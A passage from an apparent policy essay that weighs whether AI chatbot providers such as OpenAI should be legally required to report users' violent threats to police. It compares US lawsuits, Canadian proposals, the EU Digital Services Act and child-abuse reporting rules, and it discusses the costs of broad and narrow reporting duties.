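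If the logs are made public, outsiders will be able to judge for the first time whether a reasonable reviewer should have seen a credible threat in June 2025, though, like a jury, they will already know what happened next.

One of Corley's reasons could affect other users. She found that OpenAI, which had cited the Stored Communications Act, had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule out that it could apply to a chatbot. But if other judges reach the same view, providers could not cite the Act as a reason not to disclose conversations, and users would lose its protection.

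Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems "a central issue". The plaintiffs might therefore win because of those responses, even if the court never rules that OpenAI had to call the police.

### Florida State University

Florida has opened a criminal investigation over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. The accused gunman had reportedly used ChatGPT beforehand, including to ask when the student union was busiest. Florida also filed a civil suit against OpenAI in June 2026.

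OpenAI has said it identified an account after learning of the shooting and gave the information to police. No published report establishes whether its systems had flagged any of the chats before the attack. The question about the student union would look harmless from almost anyone, so the systems might well have given it a low risk score.

Whether the gunman's conversations were flagged matters a great deal for any duty to report. If nothing was flagged, nobody at OpenAI had a warning to pass on, and the state would have to base its case on what ChatGPT told the gunman. A prosecutor would need to show that a company can be criminally responsible for a model's answers even though no employee saw them. If a flag was waiting for review, or a reviewer had dismissed it, the case would be much more like Tumbler Ridge.

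### Would liability discourage reading?

A duty that begins when somebody reads a conversation gives the provider a reason not to read it. American internet companies had this problem in the 1990s. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material on its service because the company hadn't reviewed it. Four years later another court held that Prodigy, which moderated its message boards, could be liable for what its users posted. Congress changed the law in 1996, partly so that companies would not be punished for trying to moderate.

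The Tarasoff rule may have had a similar effect on therapists. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over several decades and found that homicide rates were about 5 per cent higher where the law required therapists to warn. Perhaps therapists avoided dangerous patients, or patients kept quiet. Differences between states can have many causes, so this is far from proof, but it is evidence against the assumption that a duty to warn must save lives.

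OpenAI is unlikely to stop reviewing altogether, since it would face public anger and probably more lawsuits after the next attack. The more realistic danger is that it could quietly raise the cut-off for flags, let software ban users without human review, or discourage reviewers from writing down that somebody seems dangerous. After the Tumbler Ridge suits, a company lawyer could reasonably wish the two employees had never made their recommendation.

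A court could ask whether the provider's whole system was reasonable, including its staffing and its cut-offs, so that a company would gain nothing by remaining ignorant. But judges would then have to decide how many reviewers are enough and how many false positives are acceptable, and a jury that has just heard from bereaved parents would struggle to consider the harmless users who were left alone.

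### What Canada has proposed

The Government of British Columbia (2026) has called on Canada's federal government to legislate national standards for all AI companies, with clear reporting thresholds "when serious safety concerns or credible risks are identified". Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, also asked for changes to the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held responsible for crimes arising from their technology.

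Only the first of these would create a duty to report. A criminal law against aiding an attack would punish a company for helping, and might not apply to one that refused every request but didn't report them. Sharma also argues that there is "no AI exemption" to existing criminal principles, which makes it less clear why the Code needs changing.

The province's wording for the reporting threshold doesn't mention imminence, the criterion OpenAI relied on when it decided not to report Van Rootselaar, so it would probably have covered her. Read literally, though, "serious safety concerns" would also cover the million or more people who show signs of suicidal planning in conversations with ChatGPT each week. And since the duty would depend on what a company has "identified", it could discourage companies from identifying such concerns, in the way just described.

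A 2011 Canadian law requires internet services to report child abuse material, but not threats of violence. Privacy law did not prevent OpenAI from reporting. Canada's federal privacy statute lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, as long as it then tells the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. The changes OpenAI promised the Canadian government in February, including direct contacts with Canadian police, are voluntary.

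Before the province had filed its suit, *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (Lee, 2026) called its legal theory new and the obstacles real. A statute would be a more certain way to create a duty to report, though it would not help the people already suing. Parliament can create that duty without having to treat a chatbot company as a kind of therapist.

### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

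The European Union has had such a duty since 2024. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act applies when a hosting provider becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The provider must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country that is, it can inform the authorities where it is established, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

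It is not settled whether this applies to chatbots. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT keeps a user's messages and uploaded files for later use, which sounds like hosting. Its own replies fit the definition less well, because the user didn't provide them. A provider might also argue that storage is incidental to a service meant to answer questions. That argument seems weak when applied to a saved chat history, but stronger for a temporary chat that the company soon deletes.

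If Article 18 does apply, it requires reporting in more cases than OpenAI's published test, because a "suspicion" is enough and the risk need not be imminent and credible. If Van Rootselaar had lived in Lyon, two reviewers who thought she posed a credible threat would very likely have had to tell the French police, whatever their managers thought about timing. Anthropic, which refused to show officers the messages in San Francisco, would also have had trouble refusing under Article 18.

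The duty doesn't cover suicidal users, who are not committing a crime, so OpenAI could keep its policy of not referring such cases. The Act also forbids EU countries from imposing a general obligation to monitor, so a company need not look for crimes to report. Article 18 therefore has the same weakness as the theory in the American lawsuits. In both, a provider can avoid the duty by staying unaware.

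### Why child abuse images are different

US law already requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to police. The largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report. OpenAI sent the centre 947 reports in the first half of 2024, 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026. At the latest rate, it makes about 300 such reports for every referral over violence.

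This works fairly well because the image is itself evidence of a crime. Possessing it is illegal whatever the user intends. Hash-matching can find further copies of a known image, and no one has to judge the user's state of mind each time.

The same threat can be harmless from one user and serious from another, and typing it to a chatbot often isn't a crime. The provider has to predict what the user will do.

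Companies also make mistakes about images, especially new ones that no expert has seen. The San Francisco father, for example, was reported over medical photographs. Some of OpenAI's reports also concern requests for child abuse material, which can be as ambiguous as threats. The volume of reports is a burden too. In 2024 the centre received about 20 million reports from all companies, and Stanford researchers found that year that police struggled to tell which ones would lead them to a child in danger.

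The American law requires companies to report what they find but, for a constitutional reason, doesn't require them to search for it. If the government forced a company to search, a court could treat the company as a government agent, and evidence from a search without a warrant might be inadmissible. A law that made OpenAI scan for threats would raise the same problem.

When companies can choose whether to search, the results are very uneven. In 2023 Google made more than a million reports and Apple made 267, mostly because Apple looked for far less. That supports the worry that legal duties will discourage companies from looking, but Google's reports also show that many companies will look even when doing so creates those duties.

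### A broad duty to report threats

A legislature could require providers to report every threat they think might be serious, and punish them for missing any. Suppose a company loses $10 million if it fails to report a user who then attacks someone, faces no penalty for a mistaken report, and spends $100 of staff time on each report. If it cared only about money, it would report any user with more than a one in 100,000 chance of attacking someone. It would have no reason to spend another half hour checking whether the user was writing a novel.

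If OpenAI then reported threats as often as it now reports child abuse material, police would receive about 63,000 reports a quarter from it. If each report took four hours of police time, they would occupy about 485 officers full-time, compared with one or two for the current 200 referrals. The work would be spread over many countries, but every other provider would also send reports.

A German law that took effect in 2022 required large social networks to send posts such as death threats to the federal police, and officials expected about 250,000 reports a year. Google and Meta won court rulings against it before it had much impact, so we don't know how many attackers the police would have found through those reports.

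Police would probably check most reports quickly and visit few people, so a report about someone like Zhou could easily get too little attention. The independent commission that CIGI describes could sort some of the reports, though it would need enough staff to avoid a backlog of its own.

A narrower duty would do less damage. It could apply only when a trained reviewer has concluded that a user poses a credible danger of death or serious injury to others, and it could protect the provider from being sued for honestly misjudging whether a user was dangerous. Zhou would have met that test. If the plaintiffs are right about the two employees, Van Rootselaar would have met it too, without anyone having to predict when an attack would happen. The law would also have to stop managers from rewriting or suppressing the reviewer's conclusion, for example by requiring the company to keep it and let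 an outside auditor read it.
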